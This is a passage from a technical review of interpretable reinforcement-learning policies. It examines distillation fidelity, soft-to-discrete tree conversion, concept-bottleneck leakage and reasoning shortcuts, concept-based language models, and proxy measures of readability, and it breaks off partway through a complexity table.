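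The earlier method of Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, produced similar mismatches between fidelity and performance. A logistic regression for MsPacman reached 82.9% fidelity but performed poorly, while a tree for the game RoadRunner outperformed its expert with 54.7% fidelity. Qian and Zhao fitted these models only to states that they judged to lie on the boundaries between actions, 36 in the case of MsPacman, rather than to everything the expert did.

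*ReShap* also prints trees that can differ from the ones it tests. It cuts the printed trees to a depth of three tests for legibility, but reports fidelity and return for the full trees. If a full tree goes deeper, the printed version may name a different action, so readers see an approximation of a tree that is itself an approximation. The questions in *ReShap*'s human study don't seem to match the printed tree either. They supply values for features 2, 4 and 12, whereas the printed tree begins by testing feature 13. The features in the questions and the sizes of their values fit the tree that Qian and Zhao describe.

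A stronger test of an explanation is to let it control the agent and compare the results in detail. In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao did this for networks that balance the pole. They described each state by a few yes-or-no statements, such as "the pole is falling left", and recorded how often a network took each action in each described state. They used the most frequent action in a state as the explanation of what the network will do there. When a first version with ten statements controlled the cart, the pole often fell or the cart left the track. They concluded that the description lacked a case in which the pole leans but stays stable, and added two statements to cover it.

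The revised explanation then succeeded in 78.16% of runs, compared with 78.65% for the networks, an almost perfect match by return. Climent and colleagues also compared how much the cart moved when both policies faced the same random scenarios, and found a correlation of only 0.26. An accident investigator needs to know what the network did in a particular run, and they concluded that the explanation may not account for that, although it roughly captures the general strategy.

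### Turning a soft tree into an ordinary one

Training by gradient descent makes many small adjustments to a policy's parameters, each in the direction that improves the return. An ordinary tree does not suit this, because a tiny shift in a threshold usually changes no action at all. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train a soft tree. Each node multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results, subtracts a constant φ and passes the total through a smooth S-shaped function. The output, between 0 and 1, is the share that goes down the first branch. After training, they convert the tree as follows:

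1. At each node, keep only the input with the largest weight.
2. Divide φ by that weight to get a threshold for the input.
3. Replace the smooth function with a yes-or-no test.
4. At each leaf, keep only the action with the highest value.

The first step can discard most of what a node does. Marton and colleagues print a soft tree for the pole task whose top node passes the following sum through the S-shaped function:

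−1.14 × cart position − 0.30 × cart speed + 0.94 × pole angle + 0.11 × tipping speed + 0.99

If all four inputs are zero, the node sends 73% down the first branch. If the cart is 1.5 units to the right and the other inputs stay at zero, it sends only 33%. The largest weight, taking sign into account, is 0.94, on the pole's angle, so Silva and colleagues' procedure produces the test "is the angle above −1.05?" In the simulator's usual units, an episode ends when the angle passes 0.21 in either direction, so the answer is always yes. A node that responded mainly to the cart's position no longer distinguishes between inputs. Choosing the largest weight regardless of sign would give the test "is the cart's position below 0.87?" and a different tree.

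Converting a soft tree to a discrete one sometimes lowers the return only slightly. In the work of Silva and colleagues, it dropped from 500 to 499.5 on the pole task. In a simulation where drones track wildfires, it dropped from −32.0 to −36.4, still much better than a neural network's −86.7. On LunarLander, however, it dropped from 97.9 to −88. Silva and colleagues also converted soft rule lists, in which each test either names an action or passes the state to the next test. On a StarCraft task, the rule list's return dropped from 11.3 to 0.7.

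The abstract states that the approach "equals or outperforms a neural network on all domains". This is true of the soft trees, but on LunarLander the discrete tree, which is the one people can read, did far worse than the network, which earned 87.7. The performance and interpretability claims are therefore about different policies.

Marton and colleagues avoid the conversion with a method called SYMPOL, which trains an ordinary tree directly. At every stage of training, the agent acts on yes-or-no tests of single inputs. To adjust the parameters, SYMPOL uses a device called a straight-through operator. It rounds each test to yes or no when it computes the action, but ignores the rounding when it works out which way to change the parameters. They compared average returns over 25 test episodes, where higher is better:

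| Task | Soft tree | Same tree made discrete | Network | Tree copied from network (depth 5) | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on cart | 500 | 128 | 500 | 446 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −77 | −205 | −72 | −97 | −80 |
| LunarLander | −124 | −221 | 241 | −197 | −57 |
| Mountain Car (continuous) | −4 | −10 | 95 | 97 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1343 | −191 | −1251 | −323 |

Conversion lowered the score on the pole task by 372 points in the experiments of Marton and colleagues, but by only half a point in those of Silva and colleagues. Part of the difference may arise because Silva and colleagues converted the best agents from a search over tree sizes, whereas Marton and colleagues averaged over five training runs. Whatever the cause, a harmless conversion in one experiment is poor evidence that conversion will be harmless in another.

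Marton and colleagues call the drop "information loss" and summarise it with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between the returns before and after conversion by their spread. The average is 3.1 for the discretised soft trees, 3.4 for the copied trees in the table and −0.02 for SYMPOL. SYMPOL's average is close to zero partly because a value of −1.04 on Mountain Car cancels positive values on other tasks. SYMPOL converts nothing, so its nonzero values must come from chance and from the choice of training settings, which Marton and colleagues tuned on the earlier score. These values give an idea of how noisy the measure is.

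SYMPOL guarantees that the trained tree is the one that acts, but not that it performs well. On LunarLander, it earned almost 300 points less than the network. SYMPOL's trees average about 50 nodes after pruning, which removes only tests whose result is already determined by an earlier test or by the input's range. For example, a state that has passed the test "x is at most 0.5" must also pass "x is at most 0.6". Unlike *ReShap*'s cut to a fixed depth, this pruning can't change any action.

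### Unfamiliar states and rare dangers

Fidelity is measured only on the states in the test set, which usually come from the situations the expert trained in. Marton and colleagues used SYMPOL to train a decision tree in a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree solved the task, but when they read it, they found that it had learned to avoid lava and keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall. It had not learned to look for the goal, and the agent got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava.

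Now suppose that a network trained in the same grid world does look for the goal, and that someone distils it into a tree that follows the wall. The two could agree in every state of every training episode, for a fidelity of 100%. The tree would still be a false explanation of the network, and it would give wrong predictions of what the network does when the goal moves. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to move the goal and compare them again.

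Even in familiar surroundings, fidelity can be high when the copy is wrong in rare dangerous states, because fidelity is an average. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 states, the vehicle is about to crash in 20 of them, and the copy is wrong in exactly those 20. Fidelity is then 99.8%. Weighting each state in proportion to V(s) − min Q(s, a), as in VIPER, gives a more informative figure. If each dangerous state has a weight of 95 and each of the others has a weight of 1, weighted fidelity is 9,980/11,880, or 84%.

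Weights don't help if the test set contains no dangerous states. If a critical situation comes up in one episode out of 1,000, there is a 90% chance that none of 100 test episodes will include it. Researchers therefore need to start some episodes in dangerous states on purpose. They should also be wary of weights derived from the expert's Q values, since a network that has rarely been close to a crash may have inaccurate Q values there.

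### What a paper should report

A paper that displays a readable policy should state which policy controls the agent after training and how the displayed text came from it. The following would let readers check the connection:

- The return of the displayed policy, in points and for every training run, next to the return of the soft tree or network it came from, on the same test episodes. The authors should run the text as printed, with its rounded constants.
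- Fidelity on the states that the expert reaches and, separately, on the states that the copy reaches. A large gap between the two figures suggests that the copy goes astray after its first mistakes.
- The fidelity of a rule that always takes the expert's most common action, together with the copy's fidelity for each action. A copy that never brakes when the expert does can still have a high average.
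- Weighted fidelity, with the most costly disagreements described one by one.
- Fidelity in changed conditions, such as new starting positions or a moved goal, and in dangerous states chosen in advance.
- Any cuts or simplifications made for display, and how often the shortened policy picks the same action as the one tested.

If the copy replaces the network, the copy's return and its behaviour in dangerous states matter most, and low fidelity to the network may be acceptable. If the network still chooses the actions, the authors should specify the states in which the explanation holds, and readers should not rely on it in any others.

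## Whether inputs and concepts mean what their names say

A printed decision tree can be exactly the policy the agent runs and still be opaque, because nobody can follow a test without knowing what the tested number stands for. *ReShap*'s trees for Atari, for example, test 16 unnamed numbers that an image network computes from the screen. Names help only if they are accurate. "Move up if the ball is above the paddle" is a clear rule, but an agent that receives only pixels first has to work out whether the ball is above the paddle, usually with a neural network, which moves the opaque part of the policy from the decision into perception.

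Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) observe in *LICORICE* that earlier work on trees, logic and programs either assumes a readable state or specifies the policy in advance. Assuming a readable state is fair for the pole on the cart, where the simulator supplies the angle, but a robot with a camera has to get the angle from an image.

### How a concept bottleneck learns

In a concept bottleneck, g turns the raw input x into concept scores, and f decides from those scores alone. Training g requires examples for which someone has recorded the true concept values c. Let L_c be the penalty for wrong concepts and L_y the penalty for wrong outputs, where y is the right answer. Koh and colleagues introduced three ways of training, which Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, write as follows:

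- Independent training: g minimises L_c(g(x), c), and f minimises L_y(f(c), y).
- Sequential training: g minimises L_c(g(x), c) first, and f then minimises L_y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training: g and f together minimise λL_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y).

In independent training, f is trained on the true concepts rather than g's scores, so it can't learn to exploit peculiarities in those scores. In sequential training, f learns from g's scores and can use any information they happen to contain. Joint training also adjusts g to improve f's predictions, and λ sets how much weight the concepts get. If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary network in which some internal values have concept names. Reinforcement learning doesn't provide a correct answer for each state, so a loss based on reward replaces L_y.

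### Leakage

Suppose that g scores the concept "ball above paddle" between 0 and 1, and that people read any score over 0.5 as a yes. When the ball is above the paddle, g outputs 0.99 if the ball is approaching and 0.90 if it is moving away, and f moves the paddle up only if the score exceeds 0.95. Both scores read as "ball above paddle", so a reader would expect the paddle to move up in both cases. It moves up only when the ball is approaching, and the named concepts don't include whether the ball is approaching.

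Joint training favours this arrangement because it raises L_c very little. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, a score of 0.99 for a concept that is present adds 0.01 to the loss, and a score of 0.90 adds 0.11. g can therefore pass on the ball's direction while raising L_c by only about 0.1, and this may improve the decisions a great deal.

Researchers noticed the problem soon after Koh and colleagues published their method. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, and found that an accurate concept predictor can rely on features that do not belong to the concept. The same year, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous scores let f use information about other concepts or about the task, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) recounts. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues linked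 leakage to concept lists that do not fully determine the right answer. They also proposed a hard bottleneck, which rounds every concept to yes or no before passing it to f.

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer in bits, and the mutual information I(a, y) is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once a is known. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares what a concept's score ĉ reveals about the answer with what its true value c reveals:

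CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

For a policy, y can be the chosen action. Suppose the ball is above the paddle half the time and, independently, approaching half the time. The paddle then moves up in a quarter of states, so H(y) is 0.81 bits. The true concept removes 0.31 bits, but the score removes all 0.81, so CTL is 0.50/0.81, or 0.62. A companion measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts.

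Across eight datasets, CTL correlated at between 0.49 and 0.84 with the accuracy that models lost when Parisini and colleagues replaced the models' concept scores with the true values. The correlation for an older measure ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) train simple classifiers on the concepts that should be least relevant to the answer, once with the true values and once with the model's scores. If the classifiers do better with the scores, the scores contain information that the concepts do not. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) compared several classifiers and found that such estimates depend on which one is used.

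A low leakage score doesn't prove that the concepts drive the decision. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score (CTL) of 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.0017, about thirty times lower, for an energy-based variant. But the variant predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so it can work without passing extra information through them. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) separately requires that each concept have the same meaning in the model as it does for the user, and that the concepts' values determine the output.

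### A simpler rule can make the concepts worse

Parisini and colleagues also looked for the causes of leakage. It rose when λ was low and when the scores could hold more information than a yes or no. It also rose in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed concepts that the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when f was too simple for the task.

That last result is a concern for anyone designing readable policies. Limiting f to a short tree or a linear formula makes the decision easier to read, but if the task needs a more complicated rule, joint training can push the extra complexity into the concepts. In the extreme case, the tree tests only concept 1, and concept 1 encodes the whole decision. Weak concept supervision has a similar effect. In a small synthetic task from Parisini and colleagues, the right answer was yes if either of two concepts held. With λ at 0.01, the scores for the first concept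 were distributed more like the answer than like the concept.

### Forcing the extra information out

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that ordinary training makes each score contain its concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information. The paper adds a third penalty, with strength γ. For a yes-or-no concept, this penalty pulls the score towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. Training also adds random noise to the score. Every state with the ball above the paddle should then give about the same score, and the noise hides small differences between an approaching ball and a departing one.

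They tested this on Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes that each contain one object. The task was to identify which of four shapes the object had. The concepts covered only the object's colour and size, which give almost no information about its shape. To check for leakage, they estimated how much information the scores contained about the floor and wall colours beyond what the true concepts contained.

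| Model | Leaked information about floor and wall (% of uncertainty) | Shapes named correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5 | 100.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 18.1 | 100.0 |
| Bottleneck that decides from rounded concepts | 18.4 | 29.7 |
| New penalty, low γ | 2.5 | 100.0 |
| New penalty, medium γ | 0.2 | 32.2 |
| New penalty, high γ | 0.0 | 30.1 |

Every concept model predicted its concepts with 100% accuracy. But the ordinary bottleneck also predicted every shape correctly from scores that were supposed to represent only colour and size, which alone allow an accuracy of about 30%. Rounding stopped f from using the extra information about shape, but the scores still contained it.

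In the row for low γ, leakage about the floor and wall is nearly gone, yet the model still identifies every shape, so its scores must still contain information about the shape. Testing for leakage of particular facts can therefore miss the one fact that matters. Comparing the model's accuracy with the accuracy achievable from the true concepts alone is a better check.

The remedy also works less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, leakage fell only from 18.5% to 17.6% at the highest γ, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leakage remains difficult for such varied data.

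### The case for leaving some leakage in

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having. Real lists of concepts are rarely complete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list will make bad predictions. In one experiment, models had to identify bird species in photographs from only 22 concepts. A strict bottleneck got 47.6% right, while a hybrid model with 500 additional unnamed numbers got 73.3% right.

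The hybrid recognised its named concepts about as well as the strict model did, and it gave its largest weights to nearly the same concepts. On average, 4.31 of the top five concepts for each species matched, compared with 4.45 between two training runs of the strict model. This overlap depended on an additional loss that trains f to answer correctly when someone inserts the true concepts. Without that loss, only 2.01 of the top five matched. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies information missing from the concept list and the named concepts still work.

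That seems a sensible trade for identifying birds, but a safety argument is different. The named concepts do not explain why the hybrid was right and the strict model wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may encourage reliance on spurious correlations, and does not try to rebut that concern. The hybrid does have one clear advantage over a leaky concept score, which is that its unnamed numbers are in a separate channel, where a researcher can measure their influence or switch them off.

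### Reasoning shortcuts

Rounding and penalties for leakage don't help if a concept has the wrong meaning altogether. Suppose a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and training checks only whether it stops when it should. If g labels every pedestrian as a red light and vice versa, the car still stops correctly every time.

Many other errors would go unnoticed too. The two concepts give four possible situations. When neither is present, g must report neither, or the car would stop unnecessarily. In each of the other three, g can report a red light, a pedestrian or both, and the car will stop. So there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways for g to assign concepts to situations that all produce perfect driving decisions, and only one of them matches the names.

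The other 26 are called reasoning shortcuts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a shortcut as a concept predictor that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, connect shortcuts to the optima of the training loss. The swapped perception already has the best possible loss, so more training on stopping decisions provides no signal to correct it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) notes that models can learn shortcuts even when they perform almost perfectly.

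A rule can also hold trivially. For example, "If there is a pedestrian, brake" is true in every frame when perception never reports a pedestrian. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats this case separately.

Shortcuts do the most damage when people act on the names. If engineers edit the readable rule to let the car turn right at a red light after stopping, a car whose perception swaps pedestrians and red lights will stop for a pedestrian and then drive on. The edit is correct, so reading the rule would not reveal the fault.

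*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the fact that "red light or pedestrian" means the same in either order. It proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of rules. For a short rule, a researcher can list the possibilities, as above. The direct remedy is to label some concepts. If g treats each kind of situation consistently, one labelled example of each of the three stopping situations rules out all 26 shortcuts.

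### Four tests and their blind spots

Concept accuracy is the obvious first check. It catches swapped names and poor detectors, provided that the test includes cases where concepts that usually occur together do not. It does not catch leakage, which occurred on Shapes3D despite perfect concept scores. Like fidelity, it can also be trivially high, for example when a detector never reports a rare concept. Debole and colleagues therefore use the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. A detector that gives every frame the same score gets only 0.5. Accuracy also depends on who supplies the labels. Debole and colleagues found that labels from vision-language models, which process both images and text, can differ considerably from those of experts.

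Another test is to round each concept score to yes or no and measure the return again. In the paddle example, the policy would start moving up for departing balls, and any loss of return would show that f had been using the decimals, but not for what purpose. A score of 0.6 may reflect uncertainty about where the ball is, and a policy that acts cautiously on such scores is using the concept properly. The test also doesn't work for a position or a speed, which can't be rounded to yes or no and can carry extra information in its last digits. A car with swapped concepts can pass the test because its scores may already be exact zeros and ones.

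Researchers can also set a concept's score by hand and see whether the action changes. Koh and colleagues proposed such interventions as a way to fix mistakes, but they are just as useful when the concept is already right. If the ball is above the paddle and moving away, the score for "ball is above" is 0.90 and the paddle stays put. Setting the score to 1 only confirms that the ball is above, so the action should not change, but the paddle moves up.

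Parisini and colleagues effectively ran this test on two models that differed only in λ. Both got essentially every concept and answer right, so there were almost no errors to correct. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with true values, the model with λ = 0.1 remained perfect, but the accuracy of the model with λ = 0.01 fell by 67 percentage points.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. Parisini and colleagues single out concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. These models are trained with interventions and often respond well to them, despite heavy leakage. On the bird photographs, removing up to 90% of the concepts left their accuracy essentially unchanged, so most of the information they use cannot come from the concepts.

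The last test changes the environment. Barbiero and colleagues define what a concept means to a person by the changes that would raise it. Enlarging an apple in a picture, for example, should raise the model's score for "size". Changes that leave the concepts alone, such as a new background, should not affect the output. For the paddle, a researcher could reverse the ball's direction without moving the ball. A drop in the score for "ball above paddle" from 0.99 to 0.90 would reveal the leak. Testing a street with a pedestrian and no traffic light would also reveal the swapped names.

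This is the most informative of the four tests because it separates things that usually occur together. But it finds only problems that someone thought to look for, and it needs a simulator or carefully edited images. An edited image may also be so unlike g's usual inputs that the score changes for that reason alone.

### Concept bottlenecks in reinforcement learning

Concept labels are harder to get for an agent than for a set of photographs, because training passes through millions of states. LICORICE, the method of Ye and colleagues, reduces the number of labels by repeating four steps:

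1. Run the current policy and keep a random selection of the states it reaches, so that they are not nearly identical.
2. Train several concept networks on the labels collected so far, and request new labels for the states on which they disagree most.
3. Train g on all the labels, then freeze it.
4. Train f by reinforcement learning on g's scores, and return to the first step with the improved policy.

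The repetition matters because a better policy reaches different states. In a game where the agent must find a key and open a door, an agent early in training sees few open doors, so labels from its first attempts would hardly cover them. On an image-based version of the pole task, LICORICE reached the maximum return with 500 labels, but only 53% of the maximum when Ye and colleagues requested all the labels in a single round. An earlier method that trains g and f jointly used 4 million labels on the same task.

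LICORICE offers better evidence about its concepts than most work on readable policies. Ye and colleagues report concept errors alongside returns. The error was 5% in both the key-and-door game and the Atari game Boxing, and almost zero in a game with moving obstacles. In all five environments, LICORICE earned nearly the same return as policies trained directly on the true concepts, which suggests that the concept lists were complete enough that f would gain little from leaked information. Because g is frozen while f learns, the reward cannot reshape the concepts. But freezing doesn't remove any extra information already in g's scores, and f is still a neural network.

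Their intervention test is less informative. They corrupted the concepts, changing each discrete one at random with probability 0.2, then restored the true values one concept at a time. The return rose as they restored more concepts. This shows that f uses the concepts, but a leaky policy could also pass the test. One could detect leakage by comparing the uncorrupted policy with the same policy after replacing every score with its true value.

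The results also show that a high return is weak evidence that an agent's concepts are accurate. With a single round of labels, the Boxing agent got 14% of its concepts wrong and still earned 98% of the maximum. When GPT-4o supplied the labels for the key-and-door game, the agent got 31% of its concepts wrong and earned 83%. In Boxing, Pong and the pole task, GPT-4o's labels were so poor that the agent earned less than a quarter of the maximum. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better, but their labels would still need checking.

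### When an object detector supplies the inputs

Many readable policies for Atari games use the positions of objects. Researchers commonly read these positions from the game's memory, as Ye and colleagues do for Boxing and Pong. This is a reasonable way to study decision rules because the positions are almost exact, but the evidence then covers only the rule. A robot would need a detector to find the objects in camera images, and the detector's mistakes would become part of the policy.

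Small errors can change the output of a rule with sharp thresholds. In Boxing, Ye and colleagues count a predicted position as correct if it is within five pixels of the truth, so the difference between two positions that count as correct can be wrong by ten pixels. A tree that tests whether one object is more than two pixels above another can then take the wrong branch even when concept accuracy is 100%. The same problem affects speeds that the policy computes by subtracting an object's position in one frame from its position in the next.

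A more useful figure would be how often the rule picks the same action from the detector's output as from the true positions. Researchers should measure this separately for states in which a wrong action has serious consequences and for states in which the detector misses an object. When an object is missed, the rule may receive a default value or an outdated position, and the printed policy usually doesn't show which. Accurate positions don't guarantee a sensible policy either, as Delfosse and colleagues found when their Pong agent relied on the opponent's paddle.

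### Language models with named concepts

Since 2024, researchers have built concept bottlenecks into language models. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) gives some of a model's internal units names such as "sport". The units' accuracy at detecting their concepts is less than one percentage point below that of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained specifically for detection. The paper also tests whether setting the "sport" unit to a high value makes the model write about sport. Together, the tests show that the unit responds to sport and can make the model write about it, but it may also respond to other things.

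Being able to detect a concept in a model also doesn't guarantee being able to control it. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) trained models to write restaurant reviews with a chosen sentiment, author's gender, cuisine and tense. Each attribute has a code of 32 numbers, and a small classifier reads the attribute from the code. One can request a positive review by searching for a code that the classifier labels as positive. The search found codes with the requested labels, but the reviews matched the requested attributes only 41% to 47% of the time, compared with 42.5% for guessing. Many of the texts were repetitive loops or had nothing to do with restaurants.

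Bing and Shao found that these codes lay three to seven times farther from the training codes than codes that worked did. When they instead used a small network that predicts the average code for each combination of attributes, the same models matched 55% to 76% of the attributes. The classifier's label was therefore reliable only for codes like those in training. The codes also varied more among reviews with the same attributes than between combinations of attributes, so they contained a lot of information besides the attributes.

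The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that the company Guide Labs announced in February 2026 (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* says the model's design "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), is more careful. It writes the model's score for each possible next token (a word or part of one) as a sum of contributions from concepts, plus a residual that belongs to no concept. According to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), the model combines concepts that have human labels with others that do not, computes what is left over, and adds the concept information back.

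Madsen and colleagues distinguish causal from semantic faithfulness. Causal faithfulness requires that the concepts take part in the computation and that their stated contributions predict what happens when someone changes them. Computing the prediction as a sum of these contributions meets much of this requirement by design. Semantic faithfulness requires that each description match what its concept encodes, and that the concepts account for enough of the prediction. The sum can't guarantee that the descriptions are right, because the contributions would still add up exactly if someone shuffled all the concept names.

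Madsen and colleagues trained models over a thousandfold range of computing power. As the models grew, they predicted concepts more accurately, relied less on the residual, and their internal concepts matched the labels more closely. This is encouraging because larger models could have been harder to interpret. However, the labels come from an automatic annotator that sorted over a trillion tokens of text into more than 33,000 concepts. High concept accuracy means that the model agrees with the annotator, whose mistakes it may learn.

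Models built to be interpretable appear to perform only modestly worse than others. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and Barbiero and colleagues report that language models built on their principles match opaque ones. Good performance doesn't establish that the concepts are named correctly, however. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. One could test for this with pairs of match reports that differ only in the players' gender. If the "sports" score changes, the label is incomplete.

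## Measures that replace human readers

A tree can control the agent and have accurately named inputs but still be too large to read. Testing readability on people is slow and expensive. A proxy such as the number of nodes takes little time or money to compute, even for thousands of policies, and everyone who computes it gets the same number. Only a comparison with people can establish whether that number is related to how readable the tree is.

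### Counting the parts

The depth of a tree measures how much work it takes to trace one action, and the number of nodes or leaves measures how much work it takes to read the whole tree. In a balanced binary tree with 128 leaves, a reader follows seven tests to trace one action and reads 127 tests to cover the whole tree.

Neither the number of nodes in a tree nor its depth determines how much work a reader will do. A tree with 127 tests and 128 leaves has a depth of 127 if every test either names an action or passes the state on to the next test. But if the first test settles 90% of the states that the agent meets, a reader will usually finish after one comparison. Both measures also treat all tests alike, so "Is the pole's angle above zero?" counts the same as a comparison between a weighted sum of four sensor readings and 0.0137.

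Ringer and Tokic measure interpretability by the number of leaves in a tree. They start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, copied from neural networks, and remove branches step by step while monitoring the return. For a lunar lander with continuous thrust, the average return fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 137 with 121 leaves, then recovered to 206 with 32. The task counts as solved at 200, so about 3% of the leaves were enough, although returns varied widely between episodes.

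Two trees for the same policy can have different scores on this measure. For example, one step of the researchers' own procedure merges two neighbouring leaves that name the same action, which lowers the count without changing what the tree does in any state. The score therefore depends on how someone writes the function down, although the researchers chose the measure because they believe it captures the function's complexity independently of how it is written.

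Pruning a decision tree removes leaves, so by definition it improves an interpretability score based on leaf count. Ringer and Tokic report "consistent interpretability improvements" in their abstract, but they concede that nobody has established how well this proxy matches human understanding. They note that people may find a larger tree easier to understand if its attributes are clearer, and call for user studies.

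Pruning a tree to lower its leaf count can also make it less safe. Ringer and Tokic's most successful method removes the nodes that the agent visits least often. They know that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, so they reject a cut if the return drops too far. But if an emergency does not come up in the test episodes, removing the branch that handles it leaves the return unchanged, and the pruned tree lacks the branch that a safety reviewer would most want to see.

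Veronese and colleagues propose four measures of the content of logical rules rather than their size. Activation rate measures how well the rules match the agent's actual behaviour, and feature coverage measures how much each feature influences its decisions. The other two measure the distance between sets of rules, which can reveal that an agent has changed its strategy even though its return has stayed the same. These measures are useful, but activation rate is closer to fidelity than to readability. All four would also stay the same if someone consistently replaced every feature name with a code such as G0034, even though the rules would be much harder to understand.

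### Running time and size in bytes

Node counts can't be used to compare a tree with a formula or a neural network. Kohler and colleagues wanted measures that work for all three, and applied them to their roughly 40,000 distilled policies, of which 35,000 were for classic control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The policies were of 15 types: linear formulas, ordinary and oblique trees in five sizes each, and neural networks in four sizes.

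Two proxies for a human reader's effort are based on the two kinds of simulatability that Lipton distinguished. The time a processor takes to compute one action represents the work of tracing that action, and the policy's size in bytes represents the work of reading the whole policy.

Comparing policies by measurements such as run time is fair only if all the policies are written in the same language. Standard software computes a whole layer of a network in one array operation, so a network with many weights may take hardly any longer to run than one with few. When Kohler and colleagues measured the policies in their original form, policies of the same class got almost the same values regardless of how many parameters they had. They therefore "unfold" each policy into plain Python, which writes out every multiplication, addition and comparison and carries them out one after another. The Mountain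 Car policy with three scores and nine constants is an example of an unfolded policy. After unfolding, the measurements reflected how much each policy has to compute.

Trees were faster than networks, because a balanced tree with 128 leaves makes seven comparisons per action, while a network for the pole task with two hidden layers of 16 units uses all of its roughly 350 weights for each action. However, networks could take up fewer bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters.

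No class of policy was best on every task. In LunarLander, a network offered the best combination of return and simplicity by either measure, while in Pong a tree did. Fairly simple policies could solve Pong, whose state has 20 numbers, and a running-robot task, whose state has 17, but no distilled policy solved Seaquest, whose state has 180. Kohler and colleagues also found that policies that were more interpretable by these measures did not always get lower returns. In Pong, only policies above a certain level of simplicity solved the game.

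One paper describes its method as validated, but its authors recruited no participants. They relied on the method's agreement with earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models with equations, and how easy a tree was to understand varied with its size. Those studies tested classification models, not policies that act over time.

The agreement with earlier work was also hard to avoid, because earlier work supports either ranking. Running time favours trees, which matches the user studies. Size in bytes can favour networks, which does not match them, but Kohler and colleagues count this as agreement with Lipton, who argued that a compact network can be more transparent than a deep tree.

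As a proxy for human effort, running time probably understates how hard arithmetic is for readers. A processor multiplies two numbers about as easily as it compares them, but a person who can see at once that 0.37 is less than 0.41 may need paper to multiply 30.830 by 0.013.

Size in bytes can penalise things that help readers. In the Mountain Car policy, replacing `s[0]` with `position` and `s[1]` with `velocity` would make the text 24 bytes longer and much clearer. Indentation has an even larger effect. Kohler and colleagues follow Python's standard style guide, which indents each level of nesting by four spaces. Written as nested "if" and "else" statements, a balanced tree with 128 leaves would contain about 8,700 spaces of indentation. The weighted terms of the 350-weight network would take about 5,000 bytes if the constants had three decimals. The tree's indentation alone would therefore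 take more bytes than those terms, even though it helps readers see the branches.

Another proxy is the time a solver takes to prove something about a policy, for example that it never fires the lander's engine towards the ground at low altitude. The paper that introduced VIPER used this measure to compare trees with networks. Kohler and colleagues object that the two kinds of policy need different software, so a difference in time may come from the tools. They timed only networks, on random questions about which actions are possible in which states, and found that larger networks took longer. Because they didn't time trees, their result can't be used to compare trees with networks. Solver time also measures how easily a solver can analyse a policy, which may differ from how easily a person can.

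### How hard the questions are

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, avoid the problem of tools by proving theorems. They consider one class of models more interpretable than another if a computer needs fundamentally less work to answer questions about its decisions. Their models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. For example, a model could decide whether a robot brakes, using sensors that each either detect something or do not.

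| Question about the decision | Tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k readings change the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular readings settle the decision, whatever the others are? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there any set of at most k readings that settles it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some readings fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to braking? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

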